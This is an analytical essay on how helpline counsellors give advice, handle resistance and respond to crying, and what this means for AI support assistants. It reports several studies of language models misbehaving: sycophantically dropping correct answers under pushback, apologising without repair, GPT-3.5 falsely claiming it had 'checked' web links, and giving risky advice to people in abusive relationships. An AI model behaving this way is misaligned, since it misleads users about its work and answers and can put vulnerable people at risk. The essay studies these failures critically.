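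A wrong guess does more harm if the model doesn't later correct it. Bensen (2026), in *Trace Mutation in Human-LLM Dialogue*, summarises work by Laban and colleagues (2025), who found that all the major models they tested did substantially worse when a request was underspecified and spread over several turns. The models' unreliability more than doubled compared with single-turn requests, and they tended not to recover once they had committed to a wrong assumption. In a 2026 reanalysis, which Bensen also describes, Liu and colleagues argue that the models have the ability but default to what most people would mean, and that making a model larger strengthens this tendency. If they are right, more capable models won't necessarily handle these conversations better. Support conversations are likely to have the same structure, because people rarely describe a personal trouble in full in their first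 message.

### Questions that miss what was said

When GPT-3.5 was told to ask questions, it asked 50% more follow-up questions than the human supporters did, as the last column of the table shows. Shaikh and colleagues then checked whether it asked in the same places as the supporters, using a measure called Cohen's kappa. On their scale, 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 100 is perfect agreement. For clarifying questions, the instructed model scored slightly below 0, so its placement matched the supporters' no better than chance, while two humans scored 48.

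Shaikh and colleagues conclude that prompting brings little improvement. This is clearly right for clarifying questions but seems too pessimistic for follow-up questions, where the score rose from 12 to 26. Even two humans reached only 36, since there is often more than one good place to ask someone to go on.

Lachenmaier and colleagues cite studies of other tasks that are consistent with the clarification result. Models in these studies asked generic questions that had little to do with what was unclear, and asked more of them as the conversation went on, whereas people usually give up after one or two attempts. In a support chat, a woman might write that her manager laughed when she complained, and the assistant might ask whether she has thought of speaking to her manager. That question also implies advice. It might satisfy a checklist of good practice, but she now has to repeat herself.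 The 999 call-taker who asked whether a woman was awake, after the carer had said she was probably dead, did much the same.

Summaries can also be wrong. While using a model for coding, Bensen wrote that he would return to a certain framework one day, but that today he had to escape the mess he was in. The model replied "Got it" and put the plan to return on its list of things to drop. When Bensen showed the exchange to models from ten families, none of them spotted the reversal without help. This is thin evidence, since he chose the case from his own chats and scored the answers himself, but it illustrates why the form of a summary matters. "So you want to leave it for now and come back to it later?" invites a correction, while "Got it" suggests that none is needed, and a user who is skimming may not notice the error.

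### Apologies that repair nothing

A model can also give the apology and explanation that a complaint calls for without understanding the complaint. Erdal calls this "performative accountability" in a master's thesis, *I thought having a robot would make my life easier mister* (2025). Erdal searched about a million WildChat conversations that users had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024, found 24 in which a user challenged an error over several turns, and analysed six of them closely. Most of the 24 came from a search for repeated apologies, so they can't show how common the pattern is.

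One user asked for a paragraph on a Canadian court case in which a patient won the right to stop treatment. GPT-3.5 described a 17-year-old girl whose parents refused to allow her blood transfusions. The user replied that this was wrong and the case was about the right to withdraw care. The model apologised, agreed, and wrote about a woman in a vegetative state whose husband and parents disagreed about her care. The user objected that the patient had made the choice herself. The model answered "You are correct" and then described the patient as comatose and unable to decide. The user finally pasted in about 175 words of accurate information, which the model paraphrased.

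In another conversation, GPT-3.5 named three wrong hymns for some lyrics, apologizing after each correction. It rejected the right title when the user gave it, and asked the user for help only after also getting the hymn's words wrong twice. In a third conversation, after a run of dead web links, it suggested that the link might have changed "since I last checked", although it had never checked. Apologies may do some harm in such cases, because they give the user reason to expect a better answer next.

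These models are obsolete, but Lachenmaier and colleagues found trouble with repair in newer ones too. After each maths answer, they challenged the model by asking "Are you sure?", asking whether it was sure of that particular answer, or suggesting the number 36, which was always wrong.

GPT-4o kept more than 99% of its correct answers to the solvable problems and about three-quarters of its wrong answers to the unsolvable ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 corrected more of its wrong answers to the unsolvable problems when the user just asked if it was sure (between 34% and 46%), but it corrected only 13% when the user suggested 36. The DeepSeek model changed between 31% and 43% of its correct answers to the solvable problems.

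These results are hard to apply to support because maths has right answers that don't depend on the user. A user who says "no, I meant my other daughter" knows what she meant, so the assistant should accept the correction at once. But it should not give way if she says the safe dose of a medicine is twice what it told her. A model that generally resists correction or generally accepts it will get one of these cases wrong.

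Users can also stop correcting before the problem is solved. Erdal describes a study by Stommel and colleagues in which a robot gave older people a spoken health survey. Misunderstandings occurred in all 36 interviews. One participant answered "ten", and the robot misheard this as "naught". When the robot asked again, the participant said "nine" and the survey moved on. A user who has corrected an AI assistant three times may also settle for an answer that isn't quite right, and the transcript could easily look like a successful repair.

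## Giving advice

Giving advice is delicate even when the call-taker has understood the problem. Someone who tells a new mother to put the baby down before he is fully asleep implies that they know more about it than she does. She may also take it to mean that she has been doing it wrong.

In *Dilemmas of advice*, Heritage and Sefi (1992) identified these two features in talk between first-time mothers and British health visitors, nurses who visit families with new babies at home. Heritage and Sefi define advice as anything that "describes, recommends or otherwise forwards a preferred course of future action", so people can give advice without saying "you should".

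### Establishing the problem before advising

Heritage and Sefi describe a five-step route to advice. In an invented example, the health visitor starts with a general question, "How's he feeding?" The mother hints at a problem when she answers, "Fine, though he brings a lot of it up." The health visitor asks when this happens, and the mother says it is mostly when she lays him flat right after a feed. The health visitor suggests keeping him upright for a while only after hearing this.

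By the fifth step the mother has helped define the problem, so the advice responds to something she has said. The narrowing question also keeps the health visitor from recommending what the mother already does. If the mother had been holding her baby upright for half an hour after every feed, the advice would have been useless and slightly insulting.

The health visitors in the study initiated most of the advice themselves, most commonly without first establishing that there was a problem. Mothers who had asked for advice were the most likely to treat it as news, responding with "oh" or "right". Those who hadn't asked tended to say "mm" or "yeah", or that they already knew. Mothers were guarded even when they asked for advice. They often used closed questions that proposed an answer, along the lines of "Should I be winding him halfway through?", which showed that they had already thought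 about the matter.

The health visitors had a reason to give advice quickly. Their visit was obligatory and giving advice justified it, whereas a more cautious approach would have given the mother several chances to deflect the advice. An AI assistant doesn't have this reason, because the user starts the conversation. But starting a conversation doesn't necessarily mean asking for advice. Feo (2012), in *Asymmetry in interaction on a men’s relationship counselling helpline*, studied 169 calls to a service that assumed men want solutions, and found that most callers seemed to be ringing to talk to someone.

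Other research suggests that the early steps help. David Silverman found that clients in HIV counselling tended to accept advice that counsellors reached in this way. Alison Pilnick and Tim Coleman found that consultations about stopping smoking ran into difficulty when the doctor treated smoking as a problem for that particular patient before the two had agreed that it was one. These findings come from observing ordinary consultations, however. A mother who describes a problem in detail may already be more open to advice than one who says everything is fine, so the steps may not fully explain why people accept advice.

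### Advising without telling

Silverman and his colleagues noticed that counsellors who lacked time for all five steps often presented advice as information. They talked about what "we" recommend to "people" in a certain position. The client doesn't have to accept or refuse advice in this form, but may also fail to connect it to their own life. An AI reply that begins "Many people in your situation find it helpful to" has the same form and probably the same weakness. The softening also depends on some doubt about whether the "people" include the listener. Pilnick, who studied pharmacists in a children's cancer clinic, pointed out that families there already belong to the group under discussion, so they may well take a general statement personally.

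Counsellors at Kids Helpline mostly avoid telling children what to do and put advice into questions instead. *Advice-implicative interrogatives* (Butler, Potter and colleagues, 2010) analyses how these questions work, and Hepburn and colleagues give examples of two forms.

A counsellor who asks "Could you talk to Gary about your concerns?" is proposing an action, and callers tend to treat such questions as suggestions. But the literal question is whether the caller is able to talk to Gary, and she knows more about that than the counsellor does. She can turn the suggestion down by answering that Gary never listens or that she won't see him until Sunday, without having to say that it was a bad idea.

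A counsellor who asks "Have you ever talked to anyone about that stuff?" is asking about the past and only implying that talking to someone would help, so the caller has no open recommendation to refuse. If she has tried it, she can say how it went, and the counsellor can drop the idea. If she hasn't, she can just say no, or say she might try her aunt, which makes the plan her own.

Neither form is neutral, because a counsellor who asks about talking to Gary has already chosen that as the option to consider. Butler and colleagues argue that, by asking these questions, the counsellor displays authority on how to deal with problems while deferring to the child's authority on her own life.

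Peer supporters have less claim to know better than the caller, and Pudlinski (2005), in *The mitigation of advice*, discusses the dilemmas that advising creates for them. He studied "warm lines", which support people who are not in crisis. In Pudlinski (2002), *Accepting and rejecting advice as competent peers*, peers ran the three lines, which served mental health clients in the north-eastern United States. Call-takers on warm lines put a solution in a question, presented it as information, or told the caller how they had handled a similar problem of their own. An AI assistant can do the first two, but it can't honestly say it has been through a problem such as divorce.

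Pudlinski's *Empowerment on warm lines* describes callers who mentioned something they might do about their problem but sounded unsure about it. When the call-taker encouraged them, they usually committed to it without hesitation, though a few calls turned into a negotiation. An AI assistant could also start from the user's own idea and encourage it, but it would have to judge the idea first, because some users will propose something foolish.

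### How often AI models advise and ask

*Therapeutic Functions in Large Language Model Responses to Emotional Disclosures* (Notsu, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) examines how recent models answer a first message. In June 2026 the researchers sent 54 invented messages about everyday difficulties to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two clinically trained coders then sorted the contents of the 162 replies without knowing which model had written each.

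| What the reply contained | Share of replies |
|---|---|
| Acknowledgement or validation of the user's experience | 89.5% |
| Suggestions for handling the emotion, such as a way to reframe a thought | 84.6% |
| An explanation of what the user felt or why | 67.3% |
| Practical suggestions, such as a draft email | 49.4% |
| A question or an invitation to reflect | 35.2% |
| A name for an emotion that the user had not named | 32.1% |

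Most replies offered suggestions and most asked nothing. Given the counts, at least 80 of the 162 must have advised the user on handling the emotion without asking a question or inviting reflection. The health visitors most often advised in a similar way, though these users had at least described a problem, and the mothers they spoke to might not have had one.

The models differed most in how often they asked questions. About two-thirds of Claude's replies included a question or an invitation to reflect, compared with fewer than a tenth of Gemini's. Gemini also often named emotions the user hadn't mentioned, while the other two models did so in only about 20% of replies. Developers can evidently build a model that asks more questions, though this study can't show whether Claude's questions were good.

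The messages ranged from venting to practical requests, and the overall figures combine them. Immediate advice is a reasonable response to someone who has asked for help with an email, but less so to someone who is venting. *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of nearly 9,000 GPT-5.6 replies to Reddit posts, separates venting from advice-seeking, which is necessary for judging whether a reply suits its post. Notsu and colleagues also looked only at first replies, so a model that advised too soon had no chance to recover.

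Longer conversations show some of the same habits. *All four leading LLMs talk more than they listen* (Fonseca, Rodríguez-Carvajal and Calvo, 2026) tested how GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Mistral Medium and DeepSeek-V3.2 advised simulated people who had just learned that a relative had dementia. All four were wordy, said more than the person they were helping, and started solving problems before exploring the situation. Language models played the people seeking help, and real people might interrupt with a question or stop reading. The judge was also a language model.

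An older study with real users found a similar imbalance. In *Evaluating an LLM-Powered Chatbot for Cognitive Restructuring* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 19 young adults held 95 conversations with a GPT-4 chatbot built to help people question distorted thoughts. The two sides sent nearly equal numbers of messages, but the chatbot wrote about 2.6 times as many words. Mental health professionals who read the conversations praised some of its questions but objected to its advice-giving and to leading questions that put it in a position of power over the user. Phrasing advice as a question doesn't soften it much if only one answer is acceptable.

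### One message, two replies

Suppose a woman writes to an AI assistant, "My sister wants me to have Mum again this weekend and I can't face it."

An assistant that advises immediately might say that this sounds exhausting, then give her five tips: tell her sister how she feels, set boundaries, draw up a rota, look into respite care and make time for herself. Each tip is sensible, but the assistant doesn't know what she can't face. She may be tired, she may have quarrelled with her mother, or something may have frightened her last time. She now has to compare five suggestions with a situation she hasn't described yet and, if she and her sister have already tried a rota, explain why it failed.

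An assistant that approaches advice step by step might say, "That sounds hard. What was it like last time?" The user writes that her mother kept getting up in the night and trying the front door. The assistant asks whether she dreads the nights or the whole weekend. She replies that it is the nights, because she lies awake listening. The assistant can now ask, "Could your sister take the nights, or would an alarm on the door let you sleep?" She is free to say that her sister works nights. A list of general tips would probably not have included the alarm.

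The second approach requires her to send two more messages, and some users would give up before they got the advice. It would also be wrong if she had written, "How do I tell my sister I can't have Mum this weekend?" She would then be asking for wording, and the assistant should supply some. When the message is ambiguous, an assistant could make one tentative suggestion and ask one question, which gives the user something useful either way.

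### Ratings, results and risks

Someone who saw only the two first replies would compare five ideas with one question, and might well prefer the five ideas. People who judge finished pieces of advice tend to rate AI highly. In Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *When AI Gives Advice*, people experienced in giving advice, such as teachers, fitness coaches and counsellors, compared replies to 50 posts from a Reddit forum on self-discipline without knowing the sources. They ranked replies from both GPT-4o and GPT-5 above the most upvoted human comment, and by a wider margin when they considered long-term benefit. GPT-4o also scored better than the newer GPT-5 on every measure except sycophancy, the tendency to please the user at the expense of objective guidance.

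*Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) summarises a study by Howe and colleagues that compared ChatGPT with newspaper advice columnists on 50 personal dilemmas. Participants rated ChatGPT's advice as more balanced, complete and helpful, though most said they would rather talk to a human about their own problems.

The strongest evidence for prompt, specific advice comes from five studies with 1,233 participants, reported in the University of Manchester's *AI chatbots can be as effective as humans at emotional support* (2026). The researchers compared AI messages (from ChatGPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) and human messages written in response to situations such as missing out on a promotion or coming home to an untidy shared house. Specific suggestions that people could act on, such as a breathing technique or a next step, made them feel better whether a human or an AI had written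 the message. Adding or removing a line of validation did not change how helpful the messages were.

It is less of a problem for the stepwise approach, which also ends in specific advice. The Manchester studies gave the supporters a situation to respond to, and Kumar and colleagues used posts whose writers had tagged them "Need Advice" and had usually explained themselves at some length, so much of the work of the first four steps was already done. Both sets of results suggest that an assistant that keeps asking questions after the problem is clear will be less helpful than one that gives advice at that point, but neither shows that five tips are the best answer to one vague sentence.

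People also want different things from an adviser. When Kumar and colleagues asked 148 undergraduates which kind of AI they would choose for a personal problem, many preferred a friend-like persona or an ordinary chatbot to one that behaved like a coach.

People may rate advice highly and act on it even when it does them no good. *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?* (2026) cites a large randomised trial in which up to 79% of participants followed a language model's advice after a single 20-minute session, even on important decisions that were hard to reverse. Two to three weeks later, following the advice had not measurably improved their well-being. So when a user accepts a suggestion, or even carries it out, that is only weak evidence that the suggestion was right.

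The stakes are higher when someone asks about leaving a partner. *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026) compares advice from four mostly small models, including GPT-4.1-nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, with the top community replies to 11,565 posts. One poster wrote that her partner tracked her location and restricted her friendships. The commenter with the top reply called this "textbook abuse" and told her to leave. A model asked whether she had tried talking openly with him about how his behaviour made her feel.

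That question resembles the "have you ever" questions at Kids Helpline, and she can just answer no. But it also implies that talking to him is the sensible next step, which could be dangerous if he turns violent when she challenges him. The community reply identifies the abuse, as the model should have done, but its author doesn't know whether she has anywhere to go or what he might do if she tries to leave.

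In *I'm Thinking of Ending Things*, Ungless and Sastry (2026) looked for such risks in two existing collections of conversations with language models. They found that the models' advice put people at risk of harm, particularly people trying to leave a violent partner. Their analysis was exploratory and can't show how often this happens. They recommend that AI companies work with specialists in partner violence. Such specialists would probably want to know whether the person is safe, and whether the partner can read their messages, before giving any advice.

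## When advice is resisted

People seldom reject advice by saying no. Advice resistance is any response that avoids accepting advice, and much of it is easy to miss, such as a silence, a laugh, or the "mm" that new mothers gave in reply to health visitors' unsolicited advice. People resist more openly when they say they already know, or give a reason from their own lives why the advice won't work.

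Saying "yes" can be a way of resisting advice. In *The Basis of Patient Resistance to Opportunistic Discussions About Weight*, Tremblett, Webb and colleagues (2023) describe a GP who began asking a patient whether she understood the medical benefits of losing weight. She said "yes" before the GP had finished, then "definitely", and added that, as the GP knew, her medical problems made losing weight very difficult. By agreeing so early, she showed that she didn't need the explanation the question was leading up to. Someone skimming the transcript could easily mistake both answers for acceptance.

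Phrasing advice as a question doesn't prevent resistance either, because people also resist questions. In *Resisting wh-questions in business coaching*, Dionne, Fleischhacker and colleagues (2024) examined about 13 hours of coaching sessions. Some clients withdrew from a question without quite answering it, and others refused to answer or disputed what it assumed. Some answered a slightly different question, which occasionally led to a more useful discussion.

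People have reason to be wary of advice even from someone they love. *Managing the moral implications of advice in informal interaction* (Shaw and Hepburn, 2013) examines phone calls between mothers and their young adult daughters. In these calls, as with the new mothers, being advised carried an unwelcome implication of ignorance or fault. Resisting advice has its own drawbacks, which may be why so much resistance is mild.

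### When the person was not asking for a solution

Jefferson and Lee (1981), in *The rejection of advice*, offered an explanation for why people resist even good advice. They distinguished a troubles-telling from a service encounter, in which someone brings a problem and the other person tries to solve it. The two are easily confused because both begin with someone describing a difficulty. A listener who gives advice during a troubles-telling treats the teller as a client. If the teller accepts the advice, she also accepts that the conversation is now about the problem and no longer about what she has been through.

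Holmes, Toerien and Jackson (2017) take up this idea in *The interactional bind of "Just [do X]"*. In one example, Katharine tells her friend Jenny that she did very badly on the law school admission test. Jenny asks how somebody else did, then whether Katharine will take it again. Katharine says no. She says that she was hysterical but has stopped crying, and that she had put a great deal into the test. Later she says she probably won't go to law school, at least not right now. Jenny asks why she doesn't try taking the test again. Katharine doubts she could put herself through it a second time, and Jenny replies, "Well, just study differently this time."

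The word "just" makes the advice sound easy to follow, which should make it easier to accept. But it also makes Katharine's trouble sound small and implies that she failed to think of something simple. Holmes and colleagues found that people who had already resisted advice kept resisting when it was repeated with "just". They searched 473 everyday interactions and found only a few cases, so they can show how the bind works but not how common it is.

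Jefferson and Lee's explanation needs some adjustment for helplines, because callers have usually asked for a service. But it fits the men on the Australian relationship line who seemed to want someone to talk to. It may also fit many AI support dialogues, since a person can type the same account of a bad day to get advice or just to tell somebody. An assistant that meets resistance could ask, "Would it help to work out what to do, or did you mostly want to tell someone?" That question would have suited Katharine better than another study plan.

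### When the caller wanted a different kind of help

Hepburn and colleagues report that callers to the NSPCC's child protection line resisted advice in around a third of calls. Typically, these callers had asked for some other action rather than advice, often an intervention that the officer knew neither the charity nor social services would make.

In one call, a woman wanted her disruptive daughter taken into care. The officer had been trying to persuade her to repair the relationship herself, and asked whether she could take leave from work while the girl was living with her. The woman said she had only just started the job. She could take leave, but it would be unpaid, and she was starting a new mortgage.

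The officer answered that "at the end of the day" it was about priorities, "isn't it", and went straight on to say that the daughter obviously had to come first. Hepburn and Potter (2011), in *Designing the recipient*, found the three practices in this reply again and again when callers kept resisting:

- **The idiom.** The officer doesn't know the woman's finances, so any specific suggestion gives her a chance to produce another detail that rules it out. It is much harder to argue against having the right priorities.
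- **The tag question.** "Isn't it" treats her as someone who can confirm the very thing she has been resisting.
- **Talking on.** The officer continues past the tag question, at the point where the woman would normally answer, which leaves less room for another objection.

The officer also used "you know" and "obviously", as if the two of them already agreed. The woman said "I know", but then asked, in effect, what use it would be to put her daughter first if they had nowhere to live.

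By the end of the call she had committed to signing up for a local family therapy group. Hepburn and colleagues credit the officer's persistence and skill. They may be right, but the officer had also changed the suggestion. The group presumably threatened her job and mortgage less than unpaid leave did, so she may have agreed because it was finally something she could do. We can't tell from the call whether she went.

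These practices also don't address the cause of the resistance. If a caller resists because she wants her daughter in care, she won't learn whether that is possible from a better-worded appeal to her priorities. An officer could say plainly what social services will and won't do, and why, before proposing anything else. Some callers might then hang up, but those who stayed would know their options.

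### When the advice does not fit the person's life

GPs had less to go on than the NSPCC officers when they advised patients about weight. Tremblett and colleagues used 237 recordings from a trial in which GPs raised the subject at the end of an appointment about something else. They found 45 instances in which a patient openly resisted. In 20 of these, the patient described efforts they had already made, and in 16 they cited a physical limitation such as back pain. In four they cited their circumstances. The other five followed a question about what the patient knew, such as "do you realize", and the patient made clear that the information was old news. (Patients sometimes combined reasons, so the counts are approximate.)

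One man explained that his wife couldn't walk and he couldn't leave her for long. Another patient, told that people should lose weight through diet and exercise, answered "which I do both". She or he had been going to the gym a lot and had still put on weight. Both patients objected by citing something the GP didn't know, or hadn't shown any sign of knowing. Callers to the peer-run warm lines resisted similarly. When they rejected advice outright, they reported what they had done or were already doing, which also showed that they could think of such options themselves.

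The GPs mostly accepted the resistance. They said they understood, sometimes repeated the patient's words about how hard it was, and offered a later appointment. Tremblett and colleagues think this may be the right approach to weight, which patients and doctors have to work on together for years. They recommend that GPs try to prevent resistance by not quizzing patients on whether weight loss is good for them, and by finding out what patients already do before telling them to change. They acknowledge that doctors may need to press harder in other situations, such as when a patient wants inappropriate antibiotics.

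The study doesn't show that accepting resistance is better for patients' health, because it had too few cases to compare with weight loss. The patients had also agreed to join a trial about weight, so they might have been more tolerant than most. The count of 45 leaves out silences and bare acknowledgements, so it probably understates how many patients were unconvinced.

### Reworking advice into words the caller could use

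Counsellors can also adapt their advice to the difficulty while keeping its aim. In *Script proposals*, Emmison, Butler and Danby (2011) describe one way counsellors at Kids Helpline do this. In a script proposal, the counsellor speaks as the caller, trying out what the caller might later say to a parent or friend. The researchers drew mainly on 50 calls from 2008, when the line took callers up to age 25.

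Counsellors typically propose a script when they have raised a course of action and the caller either objects to it or can't say how they would carry it out. The script is meant to get past that difficulty.

For example, a 12-year-old girl had lost her group of friends after another pupil said untrue things about her. The counsellor asked whether she might talk to them, and she thought it could be worth it. When the counsellor asked what she could say, she wasn't sure, so the counsellor asked instead what she would want them to know. The girl said that "it just gets lonely", and that she wanted to be friends with everyone again. The counsellor put these together, adding only "sad", and suggested she could say that what the other girl did had made her feel lonely and sad, and that she would really like them all to be friends again. The counsellor added that it might not work but was worth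 trying.

Emmison and colleagues use the sociologist Erving Goffman's distinction between the person who speaks some words, the person who composes them, and the person whose position they express. The counsellor composes and speaks the script, but it expresses the girl's position. They argue that such direct advice can therefore fit a policy of helping children find their own solutions. This is persuasive for the girl's script because nearly all the ideas in it are hers. A counsellor who scripted a new plan for a caller would have a weaker claim to be following the policy, even if the wording sounded natural.

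Another caller, a woman of 24, was tired of hearing about her mother's troubles with a partner. The counsellor said it was her mother's life and the caller should let her live it. The caller had already told her mother much the same. The counsellor then suggested a blunter script, "Mum, I'm not your counsellor, and I'm not your mother", and adding that it was none of her business. When the counsellor asked whether she could say that, the caller said yes, because she was quite cruel to her mother now. Her answer suggests that she may already have had the nerve to say it and didn't need the script.

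Emmison and colleagues conclude that script proposals are good counselling practice, but the callers' next turns support this unevenly. The 12-year-old answered her script with "yeah", which may mean agreement or very little. A call from a young woman who was worried about her cousin gives better evidence. After the counsellor contrasted an accusing way to start the conversation with a caring one, the caller offered her own version, "so just say like I'm worried about you", which shows that she understood the advice well enough to reword it. The researchers didn't follow up with the callers, so it is unknown whether any of them used a script.

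Language models readily write scripts, but they could also use the counsellor's earlier question. If a user says he doesn't know how to refuse his brother a loan, the assistant can ask what he most wants his brother to understand before drafting anything. Otherwise, it may write a polite message that his brother would immediately recognise as someone else's.

### What AI assistants do under pushback

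Suppose a man tells an AI assistant that he lies awake worrying about his debts. The assistant suggests talking to his wife, and he writes, "I can't, she's just had a baby." The assistant might respond in several ways.

| Response to the resistance | Invented reply |
|---|---|
| Repeating the advice | "I understand, but honesty matters in a marriage. Just pick a quiet moment." |
| Dropping it at once | "You're right, you know her best. Let's leave that." |
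| Reworking it around the obstacle | "Would it be easier to tell her once you've seen a debt adviser and have a plan to show her?" |

Repeating the advice puts him in the same bind as Katharine. Dropping it respects his judgement but abandons its aim, which was that he shouldn't have to face the debts alone. The reworked advice keeps that aim and takes the baby into account. It also gives him something to correct if the baby isn't the real obstacle.

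Human counsellors also mishandle resistance. *Multi-dimensional Assessment and Explainable Feedback for Counselor Responses to Client Resistance* (2026) points out that they usually get little feedback on how they respond to it, and that the feedback comes late, so they may keep repeating habits that make the resistance worse. Poor handling can damage the relationship with the client or end the counselling early.

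*When Clients Stop Following* (2026) tested 19 models as counsellors, each with simulated clients who were designed to resist and others who were not. A language model scored the conversations. General-purpose models scored higher on most measures than models built for counselling, and their simulated clients cooperated in more than 70% of turns. The counselling models provoked more argument and denial.

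The researchers don't count this as a success for the general-purpose models. When clients resisted, these models did much more explaining of psychology and asking clients about themselves, and avoided engaging with the resistance directly. The researchers think the judge was rewarding fluency and avoidance, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to audit conversations by machine. But the two strategies should be judged separately, because explaining how stress works can be a way of changing the subject, while asking a client what stands in the way is often the best response to resistance, and the GPs should have done it sooner. A simulated client may also be easier to placate than a frightened or angry person, so the 70% is weak evidence of how real users would react.

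*Beyond Compliance* (2026) introduces a measure of how often a model's turns provoke resistance, as an indirect sign of whether those turns were appropriate. A model could do well on this measure by never suggesting anything, so the researchers also had four professional counsellors rate how well each model dealt with resistance when it occurred, which is more relevant.

### Giving way and being kind

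A model that drops good advice as soon as a user objects may be sycophantic. In *ELEPHANT* (2025), Cheng and colleagues broadened the idea to social sycophancy, which they define as excessively preserving a user's "face", the self-image a person wants others to accept. They compared eight models with humans on two sets of advice questions. They also found that the preference data developers use in training implicitly rewards this behaviour.

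A later version of the test has four parts, which *Sweet Talkers* (2026) lists as validation, indirectness, framing and moral. The first three measure whether a reply acknowledges the user's feelings, hedges its suggestions, and accepts the user's framing of the problem. Accepting the user's framing matters most in first replies to people in distress. The moral part checks whether a model backs whichever side of a conflict the user is on.

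*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) applies the test to models at successive stages of training, using 3,027 advice questions, 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong, and 3,777 statements with a built-in assumption. But the test would presumably count some helpline practices towards a model's sycophancy score. Kids Helpline counsellors deliberately phrase advice as indirect suggestions, such as "Could you talk to Gary about your concerns?", and a counsellor who tells a lonely child "yeah, absolutely" is validating her. The test's human comparison also comes from crowdsourced replies to advice questions, not from trained call-takers.

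*FIGS* (2026) makes the same objection to counting warmth as sycophancy and backs it with an experiment. The researchers used GPT-5.6-Luna to write cold replies that would score as low as possible on validation, indirectness and framing. These replies passed both ELEPHANT and the researchers' own sycophancy measure, but most failed a separate measure of whether the validation was appropriate. A developer who trained only for a low ELEPHANT score could end up with an assistant that is blunt to people who are upset.

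ELEPHANT's three reply-level scores also assess single replies, before the user has pushed back. FIGS runs over several turns and tests whether a model weakens an earlier judgement under pressure, which is much closer to advice resistance, but pressure is easy to confuse with new information. The maths tests described earlier used the question "Are you sure?", which contains no new information, so a model had no reason to abandon a correct answer. The man whose wife couldn't walk gave his GP a good reason to change the advice. A fair test would include both kinds of objection and check that the model changes its advice only when the user gives it a good reason. In the debt example, "I don't want to talk about my wife" and "My wife already knows" should lead to different replies, though neither is a reason to repeat the suggestion.

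### Should an assistant persist?

The child protection calls offer some support for persistence. A caller's first objection may be a reflex, and an officer who gave up when the mortgage came up would never have got as far as discussing the therapy group. The officer was also acting for a child who wasn't on the line. Crisis negotiators keep going after refusals because a life may depend on it.

An AI assistant usually has no such duty to a third person and knows only what the user has typed. The officers' practices work partly because they are hard to answer. A reply about priorities doesn't help a user who has explained that she can't afford unpaid leave, and it may make her feel guilty. Some human advisers respond to resistance by relying on their authority. According to *An epistemic interpretation of responses to advice resistance on Chinese phone-ins* (2023), hosts of family counselling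 programmes often maintain their standing as the one who knows better, or establish it on another subject. An assistant that did this would be claiming to know better than the user about a family it had only just heard of.

There is also little evidence that people follow AI advice too rarely. In the large trial mentioned earlier, many participants followed a model's advice without any measurable gain in well-being. More persuasive replies might get more people to follow advice without helping them more. A call-taker can press advice only until the call ends, but an assistant can repeat it every evening without getting tired or embarrassed.

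An assistant still shouldn't agree with whatever the user says next. It should hold to a fact such as a safe dose, which it can state with more confidence than advice on how to run a marriage. The man with the debts may have good reasons for not telling his wife this week, and the assistant can accept that. If he adds that he has stopped opening the lender's letters, it should tell him that they may contain a deadline and offer to go through them with him.

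## Responding to distress

The mother who told an NSPCC officer about her new mortgage was upset as well as reluctant. In *Understanding mixed emotions in organized helping through emotionography*, Hepburn and Potter (2023) noted a wet sniff just before she answered and a tremor in her voice on the word "unpaid". Neither would show in an ordinary transcript. Call-takers have to respond to signs like these while getting the details they need, but a text-based assistant can't hear them.

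### Why crying is hard to answer

When researchers started working with the NSPCC's helpline in the late 1990s, its call-takers chose crying and upset as the first topic to study. Hepburn and colleagues describe a call that shows why. A 12-year-old girl rang about a friend of the same age, who had told her she was being sexually abused by her mother's boyfriend. The call-taker urged the girl to put her friend on the line. The friend said she was okay, but as soon as the call-taker began to raise the subject, she burst into tears and said she couldn't talk. The first girl came back on and ended the call about a minute later, before the call-taker could find out more.

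*Crying* (Hepburn, 2004) separates crying into features a listener can hear: whispering, sniffing, a wobbly voice, high pitch, breathiness, sobbing and silence. It also shows how to transcribe each one. Psychologists had mostly studied crying through questionnaires, which treat it as a single thing that a person either does or doesn't do. A caller may whisper or fall silent without sobbing, and a call-taker who notices can respond at that point.

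Crying is harder to answer than a complaint or a question because the caller hasn't said anything the call-taker could agree with or reply to. The caller may not want anyone to mention the crying. Callers also often break down while describing the abuse, which is the part the call-taker most needs to hear.

### Three responses

Hepburn and Potter (2007), in *Crying receipts*, studied 14 child protection calls in which the caller showed signs of crying, about 10% of their collection. Officers in these calls expressed sympathy through tone of voice. They also often told the caller to take their time, or named the caller's feelings in a way the researchers call empathic. They rarely did either in other calls.

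| Response | What the call-taker does | When it is useful |
|---|---|---|
| "Take your time" | Allows the caller to answer late | The caller is trying to speak and can't |
| Sympathy carried by tone | Says something short, such as "okay", "oh" or "aw", in a soft, stretched, breathy or high-pitched voice | The caller is upset but the call can continue |
| Empathic turn | Names the caller's state and marks that the call-taker knows it only indirectly | The caller has stopped responding, for instance to advice |

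A silence after a question normally means the other person has failed to answer. By saying "Take your time," the call-taker allows the silence, so the caller no longer has to hurry or explain.

An empathic turn names the caller's feeling and, less obviously, treats the caller as the authority on it. In "I can hear that you are very upset", the words "I can hear" do this by showing how the call-taker knows. She could also add "I guess", or end with "isn't it" to invite the caller to confirm what she has said. "You're devastated" only names a feeling, and a caller who is mainly angry would have to contradict it.

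This definition concerns what people say and when, not what they feel. An exhausted call-taker can produce an empathic turn, and so can a language model. The definition makes the two comparable, but it leaves out whether anyone feels anything on the caller's behalf, which callers may care about.

Officers used some combination of "take your time" and empathic turns in ten of the 14 calls. In two of the four calls without these responses, the callers cried only a little and still finished their reports. In the other two, the callers hung up. Two calls are too few to show that the missing responses caused the callers to hang up, especially since a caller who hangs up quickly leaves the officer little time to respond.

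### The distraught father

The most fully described call came from a father whose son had just phoned to tell him about an attack. The police already knew about it. The officer on the call was taking down the details to pass on, and the father had been composed until he came to describe the attack.

The father confirmed that the attacker had grabbed his son round the throat, and the officer repeated the words. He sniffed and breathed out heavily, with short pauses in between, and she said "Okay" in a high, breathy, slightly stretched voice. Her tone expressed sympathy at the first audible signs that he was upset.

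She then waited 3.3 seconds. People usually leave about a fifth of a second between turns, so he had a long time to continue if he could. When he didn't, she supplied the next detail herself, that his son's head had hit the wall, and he whispered yes. About a second later she said "Okay take your time", by which point he had shown that he was trying to answer and could barely do it.

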